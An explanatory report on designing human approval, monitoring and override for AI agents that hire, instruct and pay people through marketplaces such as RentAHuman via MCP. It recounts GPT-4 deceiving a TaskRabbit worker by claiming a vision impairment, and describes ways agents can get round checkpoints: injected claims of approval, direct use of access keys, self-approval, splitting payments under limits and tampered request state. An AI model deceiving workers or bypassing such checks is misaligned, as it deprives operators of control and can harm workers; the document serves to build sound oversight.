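# Human approval and override when AI agents hire, direct and pay people

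## How AI agents hire people, and where a person can step in

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking a series of actions through software. When an agent has a budget and access to a job marketplace, those actions can include posting a task, choosing someone to do it, sending that person instructions and paying them. Human approval lets a person decide on such an action before it takes effect, and override lets a person stop, change or reverse it later.

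The operator is the person or firm that the agent acts for and whose money it spends. The worker is someone the agent engages from outside the operator's existing staff. The reviewer decides on an action the agent has proposed. In a small firm the reviewer is usually the operator, and in a larger one it may be an employee. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises the hiring software as a person. According to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*, the terms of RentAHuman, the best-known marketplace for agents, make the client responsible for what its agent does and for paying the people the agent recruits. The operator is therefore responsible for the agent's mistakes whether or not anyone reviewed them first.

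A small firm might need photographs of ten shopfronts in ten cities within two days, and tell its agent to arrange them at $35 a visit, $350 in all. This is a typical errand. RentAHuman suggests on its homepage that users send someone to inspect a storefront, and its launch post, on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, lists in-store photographs among the jobs it has already handled.

### Tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

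A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it produces a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with specific inputs. The software around the model runs the function and returns the result, and the model then produces its next call or stops.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that agents use to discover and call outside tools. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*) and donated it a year later to a fund under the Linux Foundation. By then, more than 10,000 public MCP servers were active, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*.

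The marketplace operates a server, and the agent's software acts as its client. The client asks for a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a formal statement of the inputs it accepts. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the call and the server returns a result or an error. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the current specification, gives the example of a weather lookup in which the call names the tool and the city, New York, and the reply gives 72°F and partly cloudy.

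A hiring call has the same form as any other tool call. RentAHuman's developer instructions, copied in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, describe a tool called `create_bounty` ("bounty" is the site's word for a paid task). Its inputs include a title, a description, the expected hours, the price and the number of people wanted. For one shopfront, the agent would enter the street address and a price of 35, and people could then apply for the task. A server may attach notes on how a tool behaves, but the specification requires clients to distrust those notes unless they come from a trusted server. A client therefore cannot simply rely on the marketplace's notes to distinguish lookups from calls that commit money.

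A person can step in after the model has selected a tool and before the client sends the call. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that the client show the inputs and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. These recommendations use the word "SHOULD", while binding rules use "MUST", and the protocol mandates no particular way of involving the user. A developer can therefore build an agent that hires people without any confirmation screen and still call it an MCP client.

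If a developer does include such a stop, it is called a checkpoint, and the agent's action does not take effect until a person has decided on it. The enforcement point is where the checkpoint is imposed, which may be the model's own instructions ("ask me before you hire anyone"), the agent software, the marketplace's server or the payment provider. A checkpoint in the instructions works only if the model follows them. The other three can block a call regardless of what the model produces, as long as the agent cannot bypass them.

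### From Mechanical Turk to marketplaces for agents

Clients have used software to hire people for about two decades. Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005, with a programming interface that let a client's program post small tasks, collect the answers and approve or reject payment. But a person normally wrote the task and the payment rules beforehand, and the program only carried them out.

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was checking the model for dangerous abilities. The center had GPT-4 ask a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers operated the website on the model's behalf, so the episode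 is better evidence that a model could persuade a worker than that it could hire one unaided.

The marketplaces that opened in 2026 let an agent do without that helper. RentAHuman launched on 1 February 2026, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026). The first offers included $100 for holding up a sign in public and $5 for photographs of things an AI might find "fascinating or confusing"; The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* called the site probably a gimmick. Other marketplaces followed the same pattern, including Human Pages, which gives agents 36 tools covering every stage of a hire, according to Glama's *mcp-humanpages*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers.

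RentAHuman's homepage advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Clubic, which saw a count above 800,000, noted that the figure does not show how many of these people have been paid. Becher reports that in March 2026, when the site had about 590,000 registered workers, a co-founder said more than 5,500 jobs had been fulfilled. That is roughly one job for every hundred profiles. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing.

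It is also unclear how many of the clients are agents. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, searched three such markets on 31 May 2026 and found 980 public listings on RentAHuman, one on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. Clients had already cancelled more than half of these listings. Of the 779 that advertised a task, 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, but nobody had verified the labels. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, a study of 303 postings, caution that a human may be directing even a job that arrives through MCP. Based on these figures, I think the mechanism works, but agents acting alone have so far made modest use of it.

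### One engagement from start to finish

The agent begins by describing the task, including the addresses, the deadline and the evidence it wants back. Mistakes are easy to fix at this stage because RentAHuman gives the agent tools to edit or cancel a posting, and a wrong address does little harm until someone applies. But a single mistake can affect many hires, since one posting can seek up to 500 people, according to the instructions in Pkg Stats. If an agent made a separate posting for each of ten cities and mistakenly entered ten openings in each, it would request 100 visits for a total of $3,500. The description also determines what workers must reveal. YeckehZaare found that 30.9% of the tasks asked for proof of identity, which a worker cannot take back after sending it to a stranger.

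The agent then chooses a worker. It can search profiles by skill and rate, read reviews, or wait for applications and pick from those. Until the agent notifies anyone, the operator can reverse a bad pick without loss. After that, the main loss is time. If the firm discovers on the second afternoon that its photographer in one city never set out, it may not have time to find another. Rejected applicants can lose too. Someone the agent excluded for a bad reason will probably never learn why, so nobody asks for the decision to be reversed.

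Once an agent makes an offer, the worker starts to rely on it. RentAHuman's `rent_human` tool creates a task and assigns a named worker to it in a single call, and a direct booking made with a valid access key is confirmed immediately, with no pending stage in which to reconsider. Withdrawing after that may mean breaking a contract. In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have enacted, lets customers reverse some mistaken transactions made through software agents, and Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) stresses that contract terms cannot remove this right. A customer who had the chance to correct an error and didn't has arguably accepted the deal. But the rule protects individuals who make an error while dealing with someone else's software, so it probably wouldn't help a firm whose own agent hired the wrong person.

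Funding the job often brings a human in anyway. A standard RentAHuman account receives a link to a payment page, which the operator can read before paying. An enterprise account skips this step and pays after the work. The money goes into escrow, where a third party holds it until the worker is paid. Clubic reports an added fee of 18%, which would bring the firm's bill for $350 of work to $413, so an agent that budgets only $350 in total would overspend. An error at this stage is still recoverable, because opening a dispute freezes the escrow until an administrator rules on it.

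When an agent instructs workers, its mistakes can have effects outside the software. If it sends ten people to last year's addresses, the firm can pay them for their trouble but can't undo the trips. If it tells a worker to step into a private yard for a better angle, the worker may be injured or someone may call the police. Corrections can also arrive late. RentAHuman sends each worker at most one notification email every four hours, so a second message sent soon after the first may go unread while the worker travels.

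Once the photographs come in, a person or software has to accept or reject them. Approving a picture of the wrong shop costs the firm $35. If a valid picture is rejected, the worker goes unpaid for a trip already made, and the firm can put this right only if the worker complains or a reviewer notices. If nobody decides in time, the outcome is set by a timeout default. In the developers' example, a task is due on 1 April, and the escrow pays the worker on 3 April if the client has not acted.

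Accepting work and paying for it can be a single action. On RentHuman, a marketplace for Russian-speaking workers, the agent's approval of a result pays the worker instantly, according to the marketplace's entry on Glama. Payment is in a cryptocurrency, and a sender cannot recall a completed transfer, so the firm would have to ask for its money back. The sum for one shopfront is trivial, but the losses add up if an agent repeats a payment or approves all ten sets of photographs using the same faulty test.

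The photographer's engagement simply ends once the money arrives. Cancelling too early, after the photographer has set off, is the harmful mistake. The firm can compensate the photographer and post the task again, but it has lost part of its two days. Employees, such as those at the agent-run shop Andon Market, have far more to lose, and reinstating someone after a wrongful dismissal does not restore the weeks in between.

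### Approval, monitoring and review

A person can oversee these steps at three different times, and people often use "human in the loop" loosely to mean any of them.

A checkpoint requires approval before the action. The firm's owner would see the draft posting, with its ten addresses, ten places and $350, and nothing would go live until she agreed. This is the only form that is certain to prevent a wasted journey or a disclosed identity document, provided she spots the error. It also delays the posting. If the draft arrives at eleven at night and she reads it at eight the next morning, nine of the 48 hours are gone.

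Under live monitoring, the agent posts jobs, hires people and instructs them without waiting for approval, while a person follows the record of its actions and can intervene. This is oversight only if the person has an override, the power to stop, change or reverse what the agent is doing or has done. An owner who can watch a dashboard but cannot cancel a posting is not overseeing the agent. Monitoring suits errors that take a while to do harm. The owner might catch a mistaken posting for 100 visits before many people had applied, but only if she was looking, and she would have very little time to intervene if a single call both hired and confirmed someone.

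In a review after the work is done, the owner examines the photographs, messages and payments. This can reveal problems that no single approval would show, such as two workers in different cities submitting the same picture. The owner can then dispute any payment still in escrow, pay a worker whom the agent wrongly rejected, and change the agent's instructions before the next job. She needs the worker's goodwill or a legal claim to recover money already released.

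A firm can combine the three. The owner might approve the posting once, leave the choice of workers to the agent while she watches for missed visits, and check the photographs herself before the escrow pays out. The agent's software must then be able to pause mid-job, save its progress, and resume when she answers.

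## Making an agent wait for a decision and then continue

Software paused for human approval long before there were agents. Business-process systems hold an expense claim or a purchase order until a manager approves it, and in 2007 a group of firms including IBM, Oracle and SAP published WS-HumanTask, a specification for such tasks that covered deadlines and escalation. The tools for agents borrow heavily from these systems. The main example in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* is an expense claim, and a Microsoft training course teaches developers to run agents' approvals through Power Automate, the company's product for automating office procedures. The programmer of an expense system knows in advance which step needs a signature, but an agent's model picks each step as it goes, so the software has to check every tool call and be able to stop at any of them.

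Suppose the agent has picked a photographer for one of the ten shopfronts. It is 11 p.m. on Monday, the photographs are due at 6 p.m. on Wednesday, and the owner is asleep. The agent's next call, `rent_human`, would confirm the booking at once, so the pause has to come before the marketplace acts on the call.

### The procedure step by step

In outline, the software around the model does the following:

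```
when the model proposes a tool call:
    look up the rule for this call
    if the rule is "allow": run the call
    if the rule is "deny":  tell the model it may not do this
    if the rule is "ask a person":
        create a request: ID, exact terms, expiry time, status "pending"
        save the request and the agent's state
        notify the reviewer
        stop

when the reviewer decides, or the request expires:
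    if the status is still "pending":
        record the decision (on expiry, "lapsed")
        send a "resume" message to the agent's software

when the "resume" message arrives:
    reload the agent's state
    if the reviewer approved, the terms match and the approval is still valid:
        run the call, with the request's ID attached to prevent a repeat
    else:
        drop the call and tell the model why
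```

According to OpenAI's guide for developers, the model can conclude that an action is necessary and propose the call, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the call.

A rule determines whether the call runs, fails or waits. The sample policy in Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, lets an agent search documents, forbids it to delete a database and requires a person to approve a transfer of funds. It also allows anything that no rule mentions, so the sample agent can write files. That default is risky for hiring because an MCP server's list of tools may change over time, as Model Context Protocol notes. A booking tool that the marketplace had just added would run without review until someone wrote a rule for it. A firm whose agent hires people would do better to block unknown tools or require a person's approval for them.

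If the call has to wait, the software saves the agent's state: the conversation so far, the results of earlier calls and the pending call. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, stores this state under a thread ID, which a program needs to resume the job, according to LangChain's *Interrupts*. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers, turns the state into a text string that a program can keep in any database. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* cautions that this string includes whatever data the application attached to the run. If a developer had left the marketplace's access key in that data, the program would store the key too.

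After that the software can shut down, so the firm pays almost nothing for computing while the owner sleeps. Temporal, which makes software for running long processes reliably, advertises that an agent can wait for hours, days or indefinitely without using computing power. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers waits of months.

When she answers at 8 a.m., the system has to match her decision to the right job. In the example from Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, the decision arrives as a Signal, a message to a running process, and the code accepts it only if its request ID matches the pending request's. With ten offers waiting, this prevents a "yes" for one photographer from letting another's booking go through.

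Frameworks differ in where they resume after a decision. The OpenAI toolkit continues from the point of interruption. LangGraph reruns the current step, which it calls a node, from the beginning. Cloudflare's Code Mode, in which the model writes a small program to call its tools, reruns the program from the beginning but takes the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating them.

If the owner says no, the software drops the call and reports the rejection to the model. OpenAI lets the developer include a message with the rejection, which is worth doing because the model may otherwise propose the same photographer again. A message such as "too far away, choose someone within ten miles" can help it make a better choice.

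### What an approval request contains

The approval request is the stored record of what the agent proposed and what the reviewer decided. For the shopfront offer it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request ID | 0417 |
| Action | `rent_human` |
| Exact terms | Worker 8812; photograph the front of 12 Mill Street in daylight; $35; due 6 p.m. Wednesday |
| Reason for the pause | Rule: ask before any offer to a worker |
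| Created | 11:02 p.m. Monday |
| Expires | Noon on Tuesday |
| Status | Pending |
| Decision | Blank until someone decides; then the answer, the person, the time and any comment |

Several published formats come close to this. AG-UI is a protocol that connects agents to the screens people use. In AG-UI's *Interrupts*, each request has an ID, a reason, a message for the reviewer, a link to the tool call, an expiry time and a description of the expected answer. Forge, an agent platform from the company Gloo, also records who resolved the request, when, why and through which channel.

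The exact terms of the action are the most important part of an approval request, and a developer can easily leave them out. In Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows*, the sample message to an outside approval service includes the rule, the type of action ("transfer"), the approvers and the time, but not the amount or the recipient. A reviewer who saw only that message could approve a transfer without knowing how much was being sent or to whom. Cloudflare advises showing the user everything the action will do, including all its inputs.

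The name in the decision field may also be wrong. As a demonstration, the same Microsoft tutorial includes a function that approves transfers automatically and returns the treasury team's email address as the approver, so the log would credit people who never saw the request. Another example in the tutorial approves sums under $1,000 during business hours and, more accurately, records the approver as an automatic policy. A log of this kind is good evidence of human review only if the name comes from the reviewer's login, because otherwise the developer's code can fill in any name.

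The owner may also want to change the offer instead of refusing it, for instance by raising it from $35 to $40 for a shop outside the city. In AG-UI, the reviewer's version completely replaces the agent's inputs. The record then contains the agent's proposal, the owner's edited terms and the result, so nobody has to work out later which parts of each version went to the marketplace.

### Six implementations

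Temporal and Cloudflare sell general systems for long-running processes, and their pauses build on these systems. LangGraph and the OpenAI toolkit are specifically for agents. Microsoft's toolkit adds rules to agents that a firm has built with other software. MCP covers a question sent by the marketplace's server.

| Software | How the wait works | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Signals | The process sleeps until a matching message arrives | The example ends after 5 minutes without acting |
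| Cloudflare `waitForApproval` | The process sleeps, for months if necessary | The example gives up after 7 days, and the developer's code chooses what follows |
| LangChain's LangGraph `interrupt` | The saved state stays in storage until a program resumes it | It waits indefinitely |
| OpenAI Agents SDK `needsApproval` | The run stops and returns a list of pending approvals | It stays paused until the developer's program resumes it |
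| Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit | An approval handler contacts the reviewer and waits | It denies the action, by default after 5 minutes |
| Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) | The server ends the call with a question, and the client calls again with the answer | The call never completes |

None of the example time limits would suit the owner. With a limit of five minutes, the offer would lapse at 11:07 p.m., while she was asleep. With seven days, the request would still be open long after the photographs were due. A developer can change these limits, but one who copies the sample code will copy its limit too.

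Microsoft's toolkit also handles the wait differently. In the *Approval Workflows* tutorial, the agent's program requests the result and blocks, meaning that it stays running until it gets one. This works for a five-minute wait, but for an overnight wait the firm would have to keep the program running for nine hours. A restart during that time would erase the tutorial's queue of requests, which exists only in memory. Microsoft recommends a database or a messaging service for real use.

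The OpenAI toolkit and AG-UI also handle ten simultaneous offers differently. With the OpenAI toolkit, the owner can approve seven and leave three for later, and the seven go ahead. AG-UI requires an answer to every open request before the agent continues, so if the owner is unsure about one photographer, the other nine offers have to wait. The OpenAI toolkit also collects requests from any helper agents the main agent calls on, so a hire still gets reviewed when the main agent delegates it.

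Until July 2026, an MCP server could ask the user a question while the original call stayed open. Now the server ends the call by replying that it needs input. The client asks the user, then sends the same call again with a new ID and the answer attached. Any of the marketplace's machines can handle the second call, because the client also returns a block of data, `requestState`, that records where the server left off.

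According to Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the server can ask the user by having the client display a short form or by sending a link to a web page outside the client. It must use the link for passwords and payment details. The user can accept, decline or close the window. Closing the window counts as "cancel", and the server may ask again later. An agent's software should do the same and never treat a closed window as permission.

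### Sending the offer only once

Suppose the owner approves, the software sends the offer, and the connection drops before the marketplace replies. The software has no record of whether the photographer has the job. If it resends the offer, it may create a second task for the same visit, and the firm would then owe $70.

Retries of this kind are normal. Temporal's *What is idempotency?* explains that Temporal repeats a failed step until it succeeds, which guarantees that the step runs "at least once". AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has the same default in its own system for long-running processes. LangGraph adds another hazard because it runs a step again from the beginning when it resumes after a pause. If one step posted the job and then paused to ask about the photographer, it would post the job a second time after the owner answered. LangChain recommends putting such actions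 after the pause or in a separate step.

Moving the action does not help with the dropped connection, which requires the offer to be idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Software usually does this by attaching a unique label, called an idempotency key, to the request. Most payment processors accept one, according to Temporal's *Activity Definition*. The processor looks up the request's key in a database. If the key is new, the processor stores it and makes the charge. Otherwise, it ignores the request. The key must stay the same across retries, so Temporal suggests combining the run ID with the step ID. The approval request's ID, 0417 in the example, would also work if each request covers only one offer.

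The key works only if the service at the other end checks it. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that MCP itself does not enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it. If a marketplace ignores keys, the firm can tell its software to try only once. AWS recommends running a step at most once for card charges and one-off text messages. With only one attempt, the offer may not go out at all, but the software can check whether the photographer is in the firm's bookings before anyone tries again.

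These keys don't block a duplicate if the model reads an error message and proposes the same visit again. The software treats the proposal as a new call with a new key, so the marketplace will accept it. A key built from the errand, such as "shopfront 4, first visit", would block the duplicate.

### Tying the approval to exact terms

The owner approved a $35 offer to worker 8812 for a job at 12 Mill Street. If the software stores only that she said yes, a different offer could go out under her approval.

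An approval could be applied to the wrong person by accident. When a LangGraph step asks several questions in a row, the framework matches the saved answers to the questions by their order. For example, a step might loop through a list of applicants and ask the owner about each one. If the first applicant withdraws overnight, everyone moves up a place, and the owner's "yes" to the first applicant is applied to the second. LangChain tells developers not to build loops over lists that can change.

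A dishonest client could also cause this on purpose. In MCP, the marketplace's server gives its `requestState` to the client and later gets it back, so the client could alter it in between. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a tool that asks the user for confirmation before deleting three files. The client changes the step number from 1 to 2 and puts a different file in the list before returning the data. The server then treats the deletion as confirmed and deletes a file that the user was never asked about.

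To prevent this, the software ties the approval to the terms. It computes a digest, a short string derived from the worker, task, price and deadline. Changing $35 to $53 would produce a different digest. Just before sending the offer, the software computes the digest again and stops if the two differ. The MCP specification also requires the server to protect the returned data against tampering whenever that data affects what the server will authorise. One way is to add a code that only someone with the server's secret key can produce. The specification also recommends including the user's identity, so that one customer cannot reuse another's approval.

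For convenience, some products let one approval cover later calls to the same tool, which works against all this. The OpenAI toolkit lets a program mark a tool as always approved for the rest of the run, and Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026) describes a similar "approve for the session" choice in Copilot Studio, the company's product for building agents. If the owner's first approval covered `rent_human` as a whole, it would be a standing authorisation with no limit on price or person, and the agent could next offer $350 to someone else without asking.

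Even exact binding works only if the tool still does what it did when she approved. The NSA points out that a trusted server can often change its capabilities without anyone's approval. The firm's software could reduce this risk by storing the tool's description with the approval and requesting approval again if the description changes, but it cannot detect when the marketplace changes what the tool does and leaves the description the same.

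### Stale, lost and missing decisions

A genuine approval can still be out of date. By Tuesday afternoon the photographer may have taken other work, or the agent may have filled the slot with someone else. Körbächer recommends putting a short expiry time inside the protected data so that a client can't use an old approval long after the reasons for it have gone. AG-UI treats a late answer as an error. The owner's request expires at noon on Tuesday because the firm would still have thirty hours to find a replacement. A time limit won't catch every change, so the software should also check that the slot is open and the money is available immediately before it sends the offer.

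The agent's own software can also change during a wait. A new version installed on Tuesday morning may be unable to read the state that the old version saved on Monday night. OpenAI suggests storing a version number with the state and keeping both versions installed until the old requests are closed.

Sometimes the reviewer decides in time but the decision never reaches the agent. Gloo reports that this used to happen on its platform. The database showed the approval as resolved, but the signal to resume never arrived, so the job stayed stuck. Gloo's remedy is an outbox, which stores the signal along with the decision. A separate process then delivers the signal, retrying up to three times if delivery fails. An outage could outlast those retries, so it would be sensible to search regularly for jobs that are still paused after a decision has been made.

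A similar problem arises in MCP when the server sends the owner to a web page. She might complete every step there without the agent's client detecting it. Before July 2026 the server could notify the client, but Model Context Protocol (2026) removed that notification, so the client now has to repeat its call to get the outcome. If it never repeats the call, the owner will believe that she has booked a photographer when she hasn't. The specification recommends giving the user a button to retry or cancel.

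Two people may also give opposite answers to the same request. Agno's *Approval*, documentation for another agent framework, describes a database that accepts a decision only if the request is still pending, so the first answer stands. The agent cannot continue from the stored record until the request is resolved.

The reviewer may also not answer at all. AWS lists approval processes without time limits or a fallback as a common mistake in oversight design. Gloo sends reminders after one hour, 24 hours and 72 hours, and rejects the request after seven days. Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24 hours. For a two-day errand, the firm would need much shorter intervals, perhaps with a reminder at 8 a.m. and a message to a colleague at 10.

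If the colleague is also away, the timeout default applies. Microsoft argues that the request should then be denied, because an action important enough to need a reviewer should not go ahead when the reviewer is absent. Denial is clearly right for a new offer, where the worst result is a missed photograph. It is less obviously right when it would hurt the worker, as when a request to pay for finished work expires. Requiring two approvers, which both Microsoft and Cloudflare support, protects better against a careless approval but makes the request more likely to expire.

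### Where to place the check

A firm that does all of this correctly may still gain little if the agent can bypass the checkpoint. That risk depends on which of the four enforcement points the firm chooses.

An instruction to the model takes only a few seconds to write. When Microsoft introduced a specification for controlling agents in June 2026, it called such instructions useful but unenforceable. The model receives them in the same stream of text as all its other input, including messages from strangers. An applicant could write in a cover note that the owner has already approved the booking, and the model might treat this as true. The model might also misinterpret an honest message, such as the owner's reply of "looks good" to the draft posting, as permission to hire.

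A check in the agent software does not depend on the model's interpretation. When the model proposes `rent_human`, the software looks for a stored approval with the right ID and digest, and a cover note cannot create one. Microsoft's specification provides for checks at eight points in an agent's operation, including immediately before a tool call, and covers what should happen when a check itself fails. In Microsoft's toolkit, an error or a missing approval handler results in denial. Copilot Studio's new setting likewise applies to each tool regardless of the agent's instructions.

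This is probably the best place for a small firm to start, but the agent must have no other route to the marketplace. If the agent can run arbitrary programs and read the firm's access key, it can send its own requests directly. The firm should keep the key in a separate program that contacts the marketplace only after finding a valid approval. The firm should also prevent the agent from approving its own offers, which an agent could do with the right access. Gloo accepts decisions through a programming interface from anyone with the right permission, and Agno lets trusted code supply a decision directly.

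A check on the marketplace's server still works if the agent bypasses the firm's software, as long as it covers every route a booking can take. It also protects operators who never set up a checkpoint of their own. But the server has no information about the firm's budget or private rules, and it depends on the client to reach a person. An MCP server must not send a question to a client that hasn't declared it can handle one. Körbächer advises refusing the action cleanly in that case, which for a marketplace would mean turning away bookings.

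With a form, the server receives a message that the user accepted, but the message doesn't show whether a person pressed the button or the client filled in the answer. A link to the marketplace's own page is a stronger check, because the owner has to log in there and MCP forbids servers to send links that open a page already logged in. An agent that controls her browser and knows her password could still log in and approve the request.

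The payment provider can refuse to release money whatever the agent, its software or the marketplace has done. But it receives only an amount and a recipient, so it cannot tell that 12 Mill Street was last year's address. Its refusal may also come too late. If the account pays after the work, the photographer could accept the offer, make the trip and send the pictures before the provider is asked to approve the payment.

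## Which decisions should wait for a person, and what waiting costs

If the software asked the owner about every step of the shopfront errand, she would have to decide on one posting, ten photographers, ten sets of instructions and ten payments, a total of 31 requests for $350 of work. She needs a rule for choosing the few actions worth her attention, and a way to tell whether asking her does more harm than good.

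### What makes an agent stop and ask

The simplest rule is to require a person's approval when the amount of money reaches a set limit. *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling agents (Besanson, 2026), gives the example of a purchasing agent that has to wait for a manager whenever an order reaches €50,000. The software needs only the name of the tool and the amount, so the check takes almost no time, and nothing an applicant writes can change the result.

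An agent can get around a limit on single payments by making many small ones. If the owner's limit were $50, all 100 visits in a mistaken $3,500 order would go through at $35 each. A $350 limit on the errand's total would stop the eleventh. Permitted steps can also combine to release restricted information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. It copies raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a trigger based only on the current action doesn't fire.

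*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for every irreversible action, including sending emails and making purchases. In hiring, an agent should need approval before it confirms a booking, because the worker relies on the job from then on.

The same guide and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) both treat novelty as a reason for more scrutiny. A firm might require approval for the first offer to any worker, or for the first task that takes someone inside a building. But if an agent is hiring one photographer in each of ten unfamiliar cities, every photographer is new, so a rule about new workers would produce ten approval requests on the first errand. The rule works better when combined with an amount or a type of task.

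Some information is sensitive no matter how much money is involved. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research prototype of a web-browsing agent that asks for approval before it types potentially sensitive information, submits a form or sends an email. A hiring agent should also ask for approval before it requests an identity document from a worker or gives a stranger the door code to a shop.

The agent's own uncertainty is the least dependable trigger for asking a person. An agent that cannot tell which of two shops the owner meant should ask her, but Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* advises firms not to rely on an agent to judge its own confidence. It recommends conditions that software can check, such as missing information.

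*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) tested how well models choose between carrying out an action, asking a person and refusing. Small open models carried out more than 56% of the actions that should have gone to a person. The strongest commercial models tested, since replaced by newer ones, chose correctly about 70–73% of the time. A small model that the researchers trained for this choice did better, and it has an adjustable threshold for acting without asking. If the model gives "execute" a probability of 0.6 and "ask" 0.3, the software divides 0.6 by their sum, 0.9, to get 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5 the action runs, and with 0.8 the agent asks. A cautious firm and a relaxed one can therefore use the same model with different thresholds. Changing the threshold never overrides a refusal.

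No threshold is correct for everyone, because people disagree about what is risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes and judge 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Real people might differ more or less than the simulated ones, but a firm still has to write down its own tolerance for risk.

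### Sorting actions into tiers

Risk tiers combine the triggers to assign each action a level of review. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests a baseline in which the agent reads data freely, needs one reviewer for low-risk changes, and needs stricter approval to make financial transactions, delete data or communicate with outsiders. Stricter approval may mean several reviewers, or confirmation through a separate channel such as a phone call.

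Applied literally, this puts nearly the whole errand in the top tier. Posting a job and instructing a worker are both communications with outsiders, and paying one is a financial transaction. A firm that hires through an agent therefore has to divide that tier further. The owner's version might look like this:

| Level of review | Actions in the shopfront errand |
|---|---|
| None | Search profiles, read reviews, draft the posting |
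| One approval for the whole group | Publish the posting; make ten offers of $35, up to $350 in total |
| Approval for each action | Offer more than $50; exceed $350 in total; send someone indoors; ask for an identity document |
| Two people | Raise the errand's budget above $1,000; change the account that pays workers |
| Always refuse | Ask a worker to enter private property without permission |

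AWS also recommends adjusting the level based on context such as the request's frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. One $35 offer is routine, but forty in a minute suggest the agent is stuck in a loop, so the software should move the forty-first up a level.

Fixed rules should determine the final risk level of each action. AWS warns that a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent could be manipulated into marking a request as low-risk. A model can still help by flagging risks that the rules miss, such as a hint of trespassing in a task description. A firm could let the model raise an action's risk level but never lower it.

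For some decisions, the amount of money involved hardly matters. In Besanson's examples for employment, every hire, promotion and dismissal goes to a person, and the software blocks the agent from seeing data on protected characteristics such as race. Hiring someone to take a single photograph is a much smaller matter than hiring an employee, but the same firm may use an agent for both.

### Cheaper ways to review

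The owner could approve the plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, cites the coding agent Devin, which stops once for approval of its plan and again when the code is ready. For the errand, the plan would be a single page with the ten addresses, the price, the deadline and the minimum rating for a photographer. People seem to engage more with plans than with single steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Users probably reject some plans because they have changed their minds, not because the agent made a mistake, but the rejections still suggest that users read the plans.

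A plan can cover only what the agent knows when writing it. On Monday night nobody has applied yet, so the owner can approve the criteria for choosing photographers but not the photographers themselves. The software then has to compare each later call with the plan and ask her again if the agent departs from it.

Approving offers in batches, perhaps at 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., interrupts the owner less often. Many jobs can tolerate the delay. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), only 5 of 20 detailed case studies needed real-time responses, and some firms had their agents process requests hourly or overnight. But an offer the agent makes at 8:05 a.m. waits nearly eight hours. The owner may also glance over ten similar offers at once and miss the one with a different price.

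A standing authorisation lets an agent take routine actions without waiting for approval. AWS advises tying each one to a specific command, set of inputs or resource, keeping it revocable and excluding high-risk actions. For example, the owner could allow offers of up to $40 to six named photographers, for outdoor pictures only, with a limit of $200 a week. But people often grant much broader permission. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of its agent's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

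Atlassian suggests reviewing a share of finished work when a firm can't check everything. Sampling is good at finding a fault that affects most of the work. If the agent's test for acceptable photographs is wrong in every city, the first few pictures the owner opens will probably show it. Isolated mistakes are harder to find. If 5 of 100 visits went wrong and she checks 10 at random, she has about a 42% chance of seeing any of them. Checking 20 raises that to 68%. She can infer little about the rest of the work unless the sample is random and the agent doesn't know in advance which jobs are in it.

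### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help the owner decide which actions to review. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong and *L* the loss if it is. Without review, the firm can expect to lose *p* × *L*. A reviewer who catches a wrong action with probability *q* reduces that loss by *p* × *q* × *L*, but the firm pays *c* for her time and *D* for the delay. Review therefore pays when

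*p* × *q* × *L* > *c* + *D*

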